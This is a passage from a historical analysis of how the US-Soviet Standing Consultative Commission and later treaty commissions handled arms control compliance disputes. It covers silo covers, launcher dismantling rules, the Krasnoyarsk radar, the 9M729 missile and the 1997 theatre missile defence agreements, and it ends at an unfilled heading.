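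The Soviets raised the complaint again in November 1978, during the SALT II talks, where they had a stronger reason to press it. SALT II would limit missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The Minuteman III carried several warheads and the Minuteman II only one, and the Soviets said the shelters made it harder to tell the two missiles' launchers apart. The Americans still denied any concealment, but they wanted the verification rules to work for both sides and offered to give up the shelters. They stopped using them in May 1979. The parties then wrote a common understanding into SALT II that banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification.

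By then the Americans had made almost the same complaint. In early 1977 they saw a large net over an ICBM launcher that the Soviets were converting at a test range. They argued that a cover over a silo could hide a change in its dimensions and would reduce confidence whatever its purpose. The Soviets replied that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity, and then removed the net. Each government objected to the other's cover while defending its own, which it eventually removed without admitting that it had been obliged to.

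### Turning "dismantled" into a checklist

The SCC had the most freedom on dismantling, because the parties had left it to write those rules. The Interim Agreement and its protocol allowed the Soviets up to 950 launchers for submarine-launched missiles, but any beyond the 740th could become operational only as replacements for older launchers. The Soviets had to dismantle or destroy those older launchers "under agreed procedures".

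The commissioners finished writing those procedures during a session that the CIA dates from 2 April to 19 June 1974. CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), the American record of the last two meetings, reports that Karpov telephoned Graybeal at 10:30 p.m. on 18 June to say that word had arrived from Moscow. The two sides met at eleven and agreed on the last open paragraph, about which shipyards could scrap submarines. They met again in the early hours to initial the texts so that they would be ready for a summit in Moscow. Graybeal proposed telling the press how long the meetings had lasted but not the time of day, to avoid speculation.

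The procedures begin from a general standard. Dismantling had to leave a launcher unable to fire a missile, and putting it back into service had to take not "substantially less" time than building a new one. The other side's national technical means had to be able to detect any attempt to do so. Most of the text then lists physical actions that would meet this standard:

- **At every ICBM site:** the crew removes the missiles, warheads and mobile equipment, and takes out the fixed equipment for launching, handling and fuelling.
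- **At an unprotected launch pad:** it also wrecks an area at least 20 metres across, centred on the launch stand, together with the control bunker, and removes the fuel tanks.
- **At a silo:** it also dismantles or destroys the door, rails, exhaust ducts, launch tube and headworks, and leaves the hole open for six months before filling it with earth.

The six months gave satellites time to photograph the result. Graybeal said the Americans proposed very rigorous rules because only the Soviets were dismantling launchers at the time, and got about 80 percent of what they asked for.

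The SCC also required dismantling to begin by the day the replacement submarine started its sea trials and, for an ICBM launcher, to finish within four months. To prevent disputes over when sea trials started, the text defines their start as the day the submarine first operates under its own power away from the port where it was built or fitted out. Each side would report its progress at the start of every regular SCC session.

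The parties later used the same method when they regulated the replacement of ABM radars. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures* defined "without unreasonable delays" as within one year. For any future type of radar, the parties would agree on the period in the Commission, but it could not exceed one year either.

The 1974 procedures applied only to launchers that a party was replacing under the Interim Agreement, so they did not cover launchers closed before 1972. In early 1975 the Soviets asked about 177 American launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had shut down by the end of 1966 without following any such checklist. The Americans replied, correctly, that the procedures did not cover these launchers. They also supplied information to show that nobody could reactivate the sites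 quickly, and SALT II later excluded the launchers by name. But Buchheim could see how this looked to the Soviets. He told the senators that some of the launchers were substantially intact, and that the Americans found nothing wrong with that "because we are the good guys".

### The forty-one late launchers

The reporting rule proved useful before anyone missed the deadline. American intelligence expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the 740 mark at a 1975 SCC session, but they reported 23. McCrory told the senators that analysts then checked and found the Soviet number correct. The Soviets were not in breach, because they had already started dismantling 34 older launchers to compensate.

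By early 1976 the Soviets had 51 replaced launchers to dismantle, and the Americans realized that they would not finish in time. Washington decided to raise the matter, but the Soviets first acknowledged in the SCC that they had missed the deadline on 41 older ICBM launchers, for what they described as technical reasons. They predicted that they would finish by 1 June. The Americans demanded that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then, and the Soviets agreed.

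The pause was a good remedy because each new submarine that went to sea would have set another four-month deadline and added to the backlog. It also gave the Soviets a reason to hurry, since they could not bring new submarines into service until they had caught up. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer at the hearing, thought the admission must have been difficult for the Soviets and would have needed approval from the highest leadership.

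The State Department reported that the Soviets met both conditions. But in September 1979 the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the Soviets claimed to have finished by June but did not finish until October, by which time several dozen more were due for dismantling. Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, read the column aloud to the witnesses. Graybeal answered that the Soviets "did eventually get back on schedule", which is vaguer than the State Department's account. The executive branch deleted the next part of the transcript.

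The two accounts may partly reflect different standards. The State Department conceded that Americans still saw "minor procedural discrepancies" at deactivated sites, but said all the launchers met the essential requirements because they could not fire missiles or be restored quickly. A launcher could have been unusable by June even if equipment remained at the site in October.

### Senator Muskie's question

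McCrory told the committee that the Soviets had missed the four-month deadline in the SCC's procedures but had not violated the Interim Agreement. The agreement limited launchers, he said, and there was no evidence that the Soviets ever had more working launchers than it allowed.

Senator Muskie was not satisfied and asked whether the procedures "in effect" clarified and defined what the treaty required, so that failing to follow them was at least a technical breach. McCrory said he was not a lawyer and would leave that to others. Graybeal replied that the procedures were legally binding and that the Soviets had not complied with them. Earlier in the hearing he had called this a "clear violation of the SCC procedures", and the only violation he knew of. But he later told Percy that he knew of no case in which the Soviets had violated the SALT I agreements. He evidently regarded the procedures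 as binding but separate from the agreements.

One can reasonably argue for keeping them separate, because a rule that the two commissioners can change so easily does not look like part of the treaty. The 1974 text allows the SCC to amend the procedures "as it deems appropriate". The commissioners could have extended the deadline to eight months, and the same Soviet conduct would have been lawful without any change to the Interim Agreement.

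Muskie still seems to have had the stronger argument on the text. The parties had agreed that launchers beyond the 740th could enter service only if older ones were dismantled under agreed procedures. Once those procedures existed, a government that ignored them was breaking its 1972 promise, even though a different body wrote the details later. McCrory's point is relevant to how serious the breach was, since the old launchers could not fire and the delay therefore gave the Soviets no extra missiles.

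The distinction let officials acknowledge the delay while still saying the Soviets had not violated SALT I. It also helped the executive justify not asking the Senate to approve the procedures, which would have been harder if a missed SCC deadline counted as a breach of the treaty.

### Critics of the record

Critics thought officials were using such distinctions to excuse cheating. The most prominent was Melvin Laird, who was Secretary of Defense when the agreements were signed. In a December 1977 article in *Reader's Digest*, he accused the Soviets of violating their treaties "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously". Graybeal thought the article stretched the facts considerably.

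Buchheim gave the official view in a written answer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He wrote that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the activity in question or later information had resolved American concerns, and that none of these activities had affected the strategic balance. This describes the III-X silos and the late launchers fairly well, but not the SS-19. The Soviets went on deploying that missile, whose size was exactly what the Americans had feared, and the dispute ended because the Americans changed what they were asking for.

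The Heritage Foundation made a more careful case than Laird. It conceded that the SS-19 contravened only an American declaration, and blamed Washington for relying on "inadequate" means. Smaller infractions troubled it more, because it thought they showed how the Soviets approached agreements. For example, the Soviets had reported dismantling some surplus ABM test launchers in accordance with the procedures, when several did not fully meet them. The State Department agreed that the report was inaccurate, but said that the launchers had no strategic significance and that it had raised the matter so the Soviets would take more care. The Heritage Foundation argued that tolerating such discrepancies invited the Soviets to take advantage a little at a time.

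Some of its evidence was weaker. It cited intelligence sources who counted 64 modern Soviet missile submarines at sea, two more than the agreement allowed. The Carter administration answered that the extra boats had not yet undergone sea trials. Under the SCC's definition, a submarine has begun sea trials once it sails under its own power away from its building port. So either the extra boats were not at sea or the administration was wrong, and the study does not establish which.

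The two camps disagreed more about how much of the Soviets' conduct was worth pursuing than about what the Soviets had done. Graybeal complained that tracking every detail at nearly dismantled launch sites wasted intelligence resources needed for more pressing problems. The Heritage Foundation wanted the Americans to insist on those details because it expected the Soviets to treat any leniency as permission.

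## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile: two disputes the commissions could not settle

In most of the SALT I disputes, the accused government either explained what it was doing or stopped, but the commissions could not settle two later disputes. In 1983 the Soviets told the SCC that a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was for tracking spacecraft, an explanation their foreign minister abandoned in 1989. Russia always maintained that its 9M729 cruise missile complied with the INF Treaty, and the treaty collapsed over the dispute in 2019.

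### Where an early-warning radar could stand

A missile defence covering a whole country needs large radars to track incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them. In 1988, Nitze and Timbie reminded Secretary of State George Shultz in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* that the American and Soviet governments had recognised in 1972 that these radars would take longer to build than the rest of an ABM system. The ABM Treaty therefore restricted where they could be built, so that a government that saw one going up in a prohibited location would have years to respond before the defence worked.

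Both countries also needed large radars to warn of an attack. Article VI(b) allowed new ones only "at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border facing outward gives the most warning, but it cannot track warheads once they have passed it towards the interior, where a defender would need to intercept them.

An agreed statement of 1972 also restricted phased-array radars with a potential above three million, but exempted those used for "tracking objects in outer space" or as national technical means. A large radar in the interior was therefore legal for tracking satellites but not for watching for missiles. Most such radars can do some of both, and the parties had not agreed how to determine which purpose a radar served.

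In *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard compares the features American analysts expected of each kind of radar with those of the Krasnoyarsk radar. Some of his information comes from members of Congress who visited the unfinished site in 1987.

| Feature at Krasnoyarsk | Bearing on the radar's purpose |
|---|---|
| Faced northeast, towards the horizon | Suited early warning; a space-tracking radar would look south, towards most orbits, and upwards |
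| Frequency of about 180 megahertz | Suited early warning; too low for good space tracking or for telling warheads from decoys |
| Cement blocks, windows, no metal shielding | Poor protection for a radar that had to direct a missile defence during a nuclear attack |
| About 750 kilometres from the nearest border | Illegal for early warning, legal for space tracking |

Everard thought the radar's features as a whole fitted space tracking best, even though its frequency and direction did not. But those two features were surely the best evidence of its purpose. A government might save money on the building, but it would have little reason to point a space-tracking radar away from most of the objects it had to track.

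### The commissioners' exchange in 1983

American intelligence found the radar in July 1983, and the United States raised it in the SCC that September. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, described the exchange based on a leaked secret report. The US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty and asked the Soviets to stop building it until the two sides had resolved the dispute. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and refused.

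Starodubov said the radar would track manned Soviet spacecraft during launch and landing, and objects in space to verify that both sides were keeping their obligations there. These two purposes matched the two exemptions in the 1972 agreed statement, so the radar would have been legal if either had been its real purpose.

Ellis replied that, from its position, the radar could not observe the launches, entries into orbit or landings of the spacecraft Starodubov had mentioned. It also resembled radars the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars, and it filled an obvious gap in their coverage. Ellis could make this case because Starodubov's claim was specific enough to check. A similar check had cleared the Soviets over the III-X silos. This time their explanation failed, but they kept building, and nobody on the SCC could rule that Ellis was right.

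The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985. Everard objects that the treaty restricted what a party could "deploy", a word the parties had not defined, and that an unfinished radar was therefore only a potential violation. The text allows his reading, but under it a government could nearly finish a radar before violating the treaty, and the other side would lose the years of notice that the rule was supposed to provide.

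The Americans had more trouble working out why the Soviets had built the radar. According to Gertz, the secret report ruled out early warning as the purpose, because a legal site on the northeastern border would have given the Soviets six more minutes' warning. American officials feared the Soviets were preparing a nationwide missile defence. In fact the Soviets had wanted early warning and had accepted less of it to save money. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), quotes two former Soviet experts who recalled that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff had tipped the decision, mainly for economic reasons. A former Soviet general whom Everard cites estimated that building on the permafrost at Norilsk, further north, would have cost about a billion roubles. Moving off the permafrost cut this to around 350 million.

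### The SCC under Reagan

Reagan's officials had doubts about the SCC well before they knew about Krasnoyarsk. Everard recounts that they postponed their first session from March to May 1981 while they argued over whether to keep observing the SALT agreements and using the SCC. When the Americans raised a concern that October about where the Soviets put their large radars, the Soviets cited "technical and practical considerations". That explanation turned out to be closer to the truth about Krasnoyarsk than what Starodubov said two years later.

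The two governments signed no agreements in the SCC during Reagan's first term, but they argued there about SALT II, which both had said they would respect although the United States had not ratified it. SALT II prohibited encrypting telemetry, the performance data that a missile transmits during a flight test, if the encryption impeded verification. When the Americans complained about Soviet encryption, the Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed to read. The Americans could not answer without revealing how they monitored Soviet tests.

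Another dispute concerned the SS-25 missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM and counted a missile as new if, among other things, its throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from that of an existing type. The Soviets had already used their allowance, so they said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13. The Americans estimated that its throw-weight was about 90 percent greater than the SS-13's. The Soviets replied that the Americans had included test instruments on the SS-25 but left out the SS-13's guidance device and its equipment for getting past missile defences. The 5 percent threshold did not settle the dispute because the parties disagreed about what to include in throw-weight.

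The SCC might have settled this by agreeing on a list of components. Everard quotes the arms control scholar Gloria Duffy as saying that the Americans apparently just accused the Soviets of a violation and told them to end the programme, while the Soviets volunteered nothing about the weight of the disputed parts. Shultz conceded in a television interview that a lawyer might read the treaty's wording as allowing the SS-25.

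Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, derided the SCC in 1985 as "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". A former Arms Control and Disarmament Agency official claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* that Weinberger had ordered Ellis to use the SCC only for accusations and had forbidden him to explore questionable practices with the Soviets. This was an opponent's account, and it is hard to reconcile with the common understanding on concurrent testing that the SCC reached in June 1985. But the administration gave that success little attention, and Everard notes that its compliance report that December did not mention the new text.

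The Krasnoyarsk radar was a real violation of the ABM Treaty, but critics suspected that the Reagan administration wanted grounds for loosening the treaty, which stood in the way of the Strategic Defense Initiative. Administration officials adopted a broader interpretation of the treaty in 1985. The critics were more persuasive when they complained that the administration treated doubtful cases the same way as Krasnoyarsk.

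### Graybeal and Krepon on using the SCC better

In their 1985 article *SCC: Neglected Arms Control Tool*, Graybeal, the former commissioner, and Krepon argued for making more use of the SCC. They pointed out that neither government had chosen to negotiate or amend agreements there, although its mandate covered proposals for both. They also thought the SCC, which could not enforce anything, would succeed only if both countries' leaders wanted solutions.

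A passage that Everard quotes describes how disagreements among government agencies in Washington limited the US commissioner in Geneva. When the agencies disagreed, his instructions became more rigid. If they could not settle on a proposal, he had none to make and could choose only the tactics he used to carry out his orders. A more useful SCC therefore depended on the President first settling disputes among his own officials.

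The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 243* (1986) gave every participating agency a representative on the American side of the SCC, which could keep the agencies informed but could not make them agree.

### From a bargaining chip to an "open violation"

The Soviets countered the Krasnoyarsk charge by objecting to the American replacement of old early-warning radars with phased arrays at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. They said Article VI forbade such radars outside a party's own territory. The Americans answered that the treaty had permitted the radars that stood there in 1972 and allowed each side to modernise them.

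According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a September 1988 meeting, Karpov, by then the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control official, replied that none of the five radars at those sites in 1972 had been a phased array. This was a serious argument, because the parties had never defined how much of a radar could be replaced before the work stopped counting as modernisation. The SCC was an obvious place to define it. But the Americans saw no parallel with Krasnoyarsk, and when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, asked to send experts to Thule, Shultz said a visit would only show that the Americans were modernising the radar.

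Soviet leaders had been considering a trade for some time. In November 1987, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, by Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, suggested suspending work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans did the same in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviets could dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The paper also advised keeping the other American accusations off the coming summit's agenda and leaving them to the SCC. Officials above the commissioners were already handling the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

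The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that Karpov publicly offered in July 1988 to dismantle the radar in return for nine or ten years of American adherence to the treaty. The Americans refused to give the Soviets anything in return for correcting a violation.

At the treaty's five-year review that August, Karpov privately admitted to William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the Soviets recognised the radar was in the wrong place. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on these talks, he tried to save it by suggesting that its beam be restricted so that it could only track objects in space, with American inspectors to confirm this. He later proposed that the two countries run it together. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, but Burns would accept only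 its removal.

The US government said in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that it could not conclude a START agreement while the radar existed. It also said it would have to consider declaring a "material breach", a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty.

The two sides then argued about how much of the radar had to be removed. In September Shevardnadze proposed an international space research centre at the site, and Shultz asked whether the radar would still be there. Nitze and Timbie advised him to insist on removing the transmitting and receiving antennas and the buildings that held them, because otherwise the Soviets could restore the radar faster than the negotiators of 1972 had intended. Karpov later offered to remove only the transmitter, arguing that the radar was useless without it. Burns asked why, in that case, the Soviets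 wanted to keep the receiver.

Another Soviet official, Yuri Roslyakov, told the American diplomat Edward Ifft that the radar was a stupid mistake. He said that those responsible were dead and that the Soviets could not accept a solution that humiliated Gorbachev. In *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, Ifft (1988) recommended that the two governments agree on criteria for telling ABM radars from space-tracking ones. He thought their failure to do this in 1972 had given the Soviets their cover story, and that agreeing now would give Gorbachev "a small fig leaf". Clear criteria in 1972 would have made the cover story harder to defend, but the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and might have built the radar there anyway.

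In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar, built inland for convenience and to save money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, he then told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty. He defended dismantling it as a way to save the treaty, clear the path to START and press the Americans about their radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, 1989). In May 1990, the Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* reported that the work had begun.

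Ellis had exposed the weakness of the Soviet explanation in 1983, and prominent American supporters of arms control later rejected it too, which left the Soviets isolated. But foreign ministers and heads of government arranged the outcome, and the Soviets gave way because Gorbachev wanted a START treaty more than an unfinished radar. Everard's suggestion that the matter was in a sense settled within the SCC, with some outside pressure, therefore gives the SCC too much credit.

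### The 9M729 and an exact range limit

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which left Russia little room to defend a missile by its purpose. Either party could convene the treaty's Special Verification Commission (SVC) to "resolve questions relating to compliance", as Reif explained in *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (2016). The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and by most accounts the SVC last met in 2003, so it had been idle for a decade when the Americans began asking about the new missile.

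The United States raised the matter with Russia from 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. At first American officials did not use the SVC, and Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US arms control negotiator, said a meeting would not be helpful. In October 2016, amid fears that Russia was preparing to deploy the missile, the United States requested an SVC meeting.

Delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) reports that both sides raised concerns but made no progress on them. The SVC met again in December 2017. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had warned in TASS's *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC’s meeting on INF Treaty* (2017) that American sanctions might prevent that meeting.

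The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what the Americans gave Russia in these sessions and other meetings:

- the names of the companies that developed and produced the missile and its launcher, and Russia's internal designator for the launcher's chassis
- the coordinates of the tests, and evidence of Russian attempts to conceal the nature of the programme
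- information showing that the missile could fly between 500 and 5,500 kilometres
- information distinguishing it from two other Russian missiles

According to the United States, Russia denied the missile's existence for more than four years. It acknowledged the missile only after Washington published its Russian name, and then said that the missile could not fly beyond 500 kilometres. The Americans complained that Russia gave them no test history to support this. Ryabkov said there was no proof of a violation, and the foreign ministry maintained that the 9M729 fully complied with the treaty. Neither government published the test data, so outsiders could not check the range, but Russia's change of story made its denial of a violation harder to believe.

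Russia also complained about American missile-defence launchers in Romania, target missiles and armed drones. These disputes were partly about interpretation, such as whether an armed drone counts as a cruise missile. The SVC was better equipped to handle questions of that kind, but the parties did not settle them either.

In January 2018 an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) answered Russia's claim about the missile's range with "OK, show that", and proposed arranging a demonstration through the SVC. On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry held its own display near Moscow, where it showed foreign military attachés and journalists a launcher and a missile container and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend. A cruise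 missile's range depends heavily on its fuel and payload, which visitors cannot measure by looking at a container. The United States announced its withdrawal in February, Russia followed, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

### What the commissions could do about a denial

In each dispute, the Americans spent about six years trying to change Moscow's conduct. The vague exemption for space tracking gave the Soviets a ready excuse for the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the exact range limit in the INF Treaty did not produce a quicker settlement, because Russia could dispute the measurement.

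The SCC was more useful because Starodubov gave an explanation that Ellis could test. The SVC had less to examine because Russia first denied that the missile existed, then gave a range without supporting data. Neither commission could make a government cooperate, but if Russia had wanted to clear itself, the two governments could have used the SVC to agree on a technical examination, much as the SCC had agreed on procedures for dismantling silos.

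The Soviets also had a stronger reason to back down, because in 1988 the Americans were threatening to withhold a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. When the Americans threatened to end the INF Treaty thirty years later, Moscow had already considered leaving it. Krepon, who calls his view speculative, suspects in his article for Arms Control Wonk that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover the missiles Gorbachev had given up, and that Vladimir Putin agreed. The Arms Control Association's *Are We Nearing the End of the INF Treaty?* gives this view some support, recounting that Russian officials suggested in 2005 that the two countries end the treaty jointly.

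## Missile defence demarcation, 1993 to 2002: when clarification became amendment

In the 1990s the United States and Russia agreed in the SCC on detailed rules for telling permitted missile defences from those limited by the ABM Treaty, but the rules never took effect. Whereas the disputes over Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729 dragged on because one government would not admit what it had built, much of the argument here took place in Washington, over whether the SCC had clarified the treaty or changed it.

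### Agreed Statement D

The negotiators of 1972 had tried to settle that question for weapons nobody had built yet. Article II of the ABM Treaty describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D covers future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, whose components could substitute for those three. The parties would discuss limits on such systems in the SCC and then agree on them through the amendment procedure.

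Either government could bring a new system to the SCC, and the other had to discuss it. Diplomats use "discussion" for talks that carry no commitment to reach a result, as the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) points out. The commissioners could draft limits on a laser defence, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve them.

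Agreed Statement D does not specify what happens if the talks fail. A deadlock would keep new systems banned if the treaty already banned them until the parties agreed otherwise, but not if it allowed them until the parties agreed on limits. In 1972 the executive gave the Senate the stricter interpretation. Secretary of State William Rogers wrote that the treaty would not permit deploying such a system, and Gerard Smith testified that a party could deploy one only if the treaty was amended.

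### The attempt to reread the treaty in 1985

Reagan announced in March 1983 that he wanted a defence that would make nuclear weapons obsolete, and the Strategic Defense Initiative began to study weapons in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty prohibited developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. In October 1985 Reagan's National Security Adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that this ban did not cover developing and testing systems that used new technologies.

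The Heritage Foundation had made the textual case for this six months earlier. It argued that Article II defines ABM systems by the hardware of 1972, so Article V bans only space-based versions of that hardware. On this reading, newer technologies come under Agreed Statement D alone, which refers to systems that are "created" and lacks the words "develop, test, or deploy". Heritage cited Webster's definition of "create", which included inventing and producing, and concluded that the negotiators had expected such weapons to be developed. It also quoted Smith's 1972 assurance to Senator Margaret Chase Smith that the treaty did not prohibit development work on a laser defence.

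On the traditional reading, "currently" shows that the list of components described the technology of the day and did not limit the definition. Article V then covers every space-based system, and Agreed Statement D adds a procedure for new fixed land-based systems, which a party could develop but not deploy. Smith's answer fits this reading too, because neither he nor the senator specified whether the laser would be on land or in space. The traditional reading also makes better sense of the treaty as a whole, because under the broad reading the negotiators would have banned tests of ordinary interceptors in orbit while allowing tests of better weapons there.

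Biden and Ritch, who took part in the dispute as a senator and a Senate aide and opposed the new reading, describe what followed in *The Treaty Power*. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, claimed that classified negotiating records showed the Soviets had never accepted a ban on testing new technologies. He also claimed at first that the 1972 Senate hearings supported the broad reading. When senators showed otherwise, he blamed "young lawyers" on his staff and relied more on a constitutional argument that a President interpreting a treaty could disregard much of what the executive had told the Senate to win its consent.

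Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and in 1987 rejected both of Sofaer's factual claims. He and Senator Carl Levin then attached an amendment to a defence bill that blocked any test the traditional reading would not allow. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the reinterpretation "the most flagrant abuse of the Constitution's treaty power" in two hundred years. The administration's case was weak because its own annual reports to Congress had described the treaty in the traditional way until shortly before McFarlane's announcement.

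The Senate went further in May 1988, when it consented to the INF Treaty on a condition that Biden had drafted. The United States would interpret the treaty according to the shared understanding of the President and the Senate at the time of consent, based on the text and on what the executive had authoritatively told senators. It could adopt a different interpretation only if the Senate consented to a new treaty or protocol, or if Congress passed a statute. An American commissioner in the INF Treaty's own commission could therefore agree on a meaning where officials had told the Senate nothing, but could not contradict what they had told it.

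The administration did not secure agreement in the SCC to the broad reading, so the reading remained one government's view of the treaty. The Soviets rejected it, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of their General Staff, called it a "deliberate deceit".

### Why theatre defences raised the question again

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired dozens of short-range Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot batteries had limited success against them. The United States wanted better theatre missile defences, which protect troops or a region from shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty restricted these defences only through Article VI(a), which prohibited giving them the capability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, but the treaty did not define "strategic ballistic missiles".

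The best available standard for what counted as a strategic missile came from the Interim Agreement. It covered land-based missiles that could fly 5,500 kilometres, but it also counted some submarines that carried the Soviet SS-N-5, which could fly only 1,400. The Congressional Research Service explains that, on this basis, a defence tested against any missile with a range above 1,400 kilometres might count as an ABM system. By the 1990s both countries had retired their short-range submarine missiles, while China had the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. The old standard put the CSS-2 in the same class as a modern strategic missile, although it reportedly reached about 5 kilometres a second and a modern strategic missile reached at least 7.

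American officials also used an informal screen called the "Foster box", after John Foster, the Pentagon's research director in 1972. He had told the Senate that tests of other defences should stay below a target speed of 2 kilometres a second and an interception altitude of 40 kilometres. The government examined any test outside the box more closely, using the criteria that the SCC had agreed in 1978, rather than treating it as a violation. But every serious theatre defence of the 1990s would have needed that closer examination, and Russia might have reached a different conclusion from the United States.

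### Four years of talks

The United States took the problem to the SCC in late 1993 and proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated the ability to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres a second. This would have allowed the Americans to build defences against missiles like the CSS-2 without amending the treaty.

Russia wanted a rule that would cover the most capable American systems. It proposed lowering the target speed to 3 kilometres a second, limiting target range to 3,500 kilometres and treating any interceptor faster than 3 kilometres a second as an ABM interceptor. It also wanted limits on radar power and on the number and location of theatre defences.

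The two governments disagreed most about the word "demonstrated". A test leaves evidence that the other side can observe. Without a test, each side would have to calculate the interceptor's capability, and they would probably get different answers. But under the American rule, a country could build an interceptor that worked well against strategic missiles and never test it against one. Some arms control analysts thought this was a real danger, because a defence that could hit targets moving at 5 kilometres a second would lose effectiveness only gradually against faster ones.

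Russia cared about interceptor speed because a faster interceptor can protect more territory. In the time an interceptor travelling at 3 kilometres a second covers 300 kilometres, one travelling at 4.5 covers 450. If we ignore acceleration and many other factors, the faster one could defend an area more than twice as large. The US Navy was considering interceptors with speeds of 4 to 4.8 kilometres a second for the same reason, so the Americans rejected a general limit of 3 kilometres a second.

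In 1994 the Americans offered to accept the speed limit for land-based interceptors and for ship-based interceptors that worked in the lower atmosphere, if they could run up to six tests a year of faster interceptors. Then Republicans won control of Congress and asked Clinton to suspend the talks. Twenty-two Republican senators complained that the growing list of performance limits would turn the ABM Treaty into an "ABM/TMD treaty" (TMD stands for theatre missile defence). The SCC postponed its discussions for the first half of 1995, and the Americans reportedly went back to limiting only the targets.

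Higher officials continued the talks, and on 10 May 1995 Clinton and Yeltsin announced principles that allowed both countries to deploy effective theatre defences, provided these did not pose a "realistic threat" to the other's strategic forces (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Missile Systems*, 1995). By November negotiators had a framework for slower interceptors. In 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, was still asking for many restrictions on faster ones, including bans on space-based sensors and on tests against targets with several warheads.

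The presidents broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. Russia gave up its limit on interceptor speed, and the United States accepted a ban on theatre interceptors based in space. The SCC then worked out the details, finishing on 21 August, at the end of its 55th session, according to Disarmament Diplomacy.

### The numbers signed on 26 September 1997

Representatives of the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two agreed statements in New York. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers interceptors that never exceed 3 kilometres a second, and the *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones.

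| | Slower interceptors | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | 3 km/s or less | Above 3 km/s |
| Target speed in tests | 5 km/s or less | 5 km/s or less |
| Target range in tests | 3,500 km or less | 3,500 km or less |
| Based in space | Not covered | Banned |
| If tests stay within the limits | The system complies with Article VI(a) | Each party still judges compliance for itself |

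The parties specified that the speed limits applied at every point of the flight, measured in a frame of reference fixed to the Earth. The choice of frame matters because the ground at the equator moves at almost half a kilometre a second, so a missile could be under the limit in a frame that rotates with the Earth and over it in one that does not. Once a party had tested a type of missile against a ballistic target, that type counted as an interceptor in all later launches.

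If a slower interceptor system's tests stayed within all three limits, the parties "deemed" it not to have strategic capability and not to have been tested in an ABM mode, even if technical calculations suggested otherwise. They also recorded that this did not change the 1978 definition of testing in an ABM mode, although systems within the limits no longer had to be assessed under that definition.

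The target limits for faster interceptors are prohibitions, but respecting them does not establish that a system lacks strategic capability. The parties left that question open for individual systems and undertook to discuss any "questions or concerns" about them in the SCC.

Russia got some of its other requests in a weaker form. The parties would exchange information each year on designated systems and give notice of tests. They would also state whether they planned certain activities, such as building sea-based interceptors faster than 4.5 kilometres a second or testing against targets with several warheads. In 1997 all five parties said they had no such plans. A party could change its answer, but would then have to discuss the change in the SCC.

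### THAAD and Navy Theater Wide

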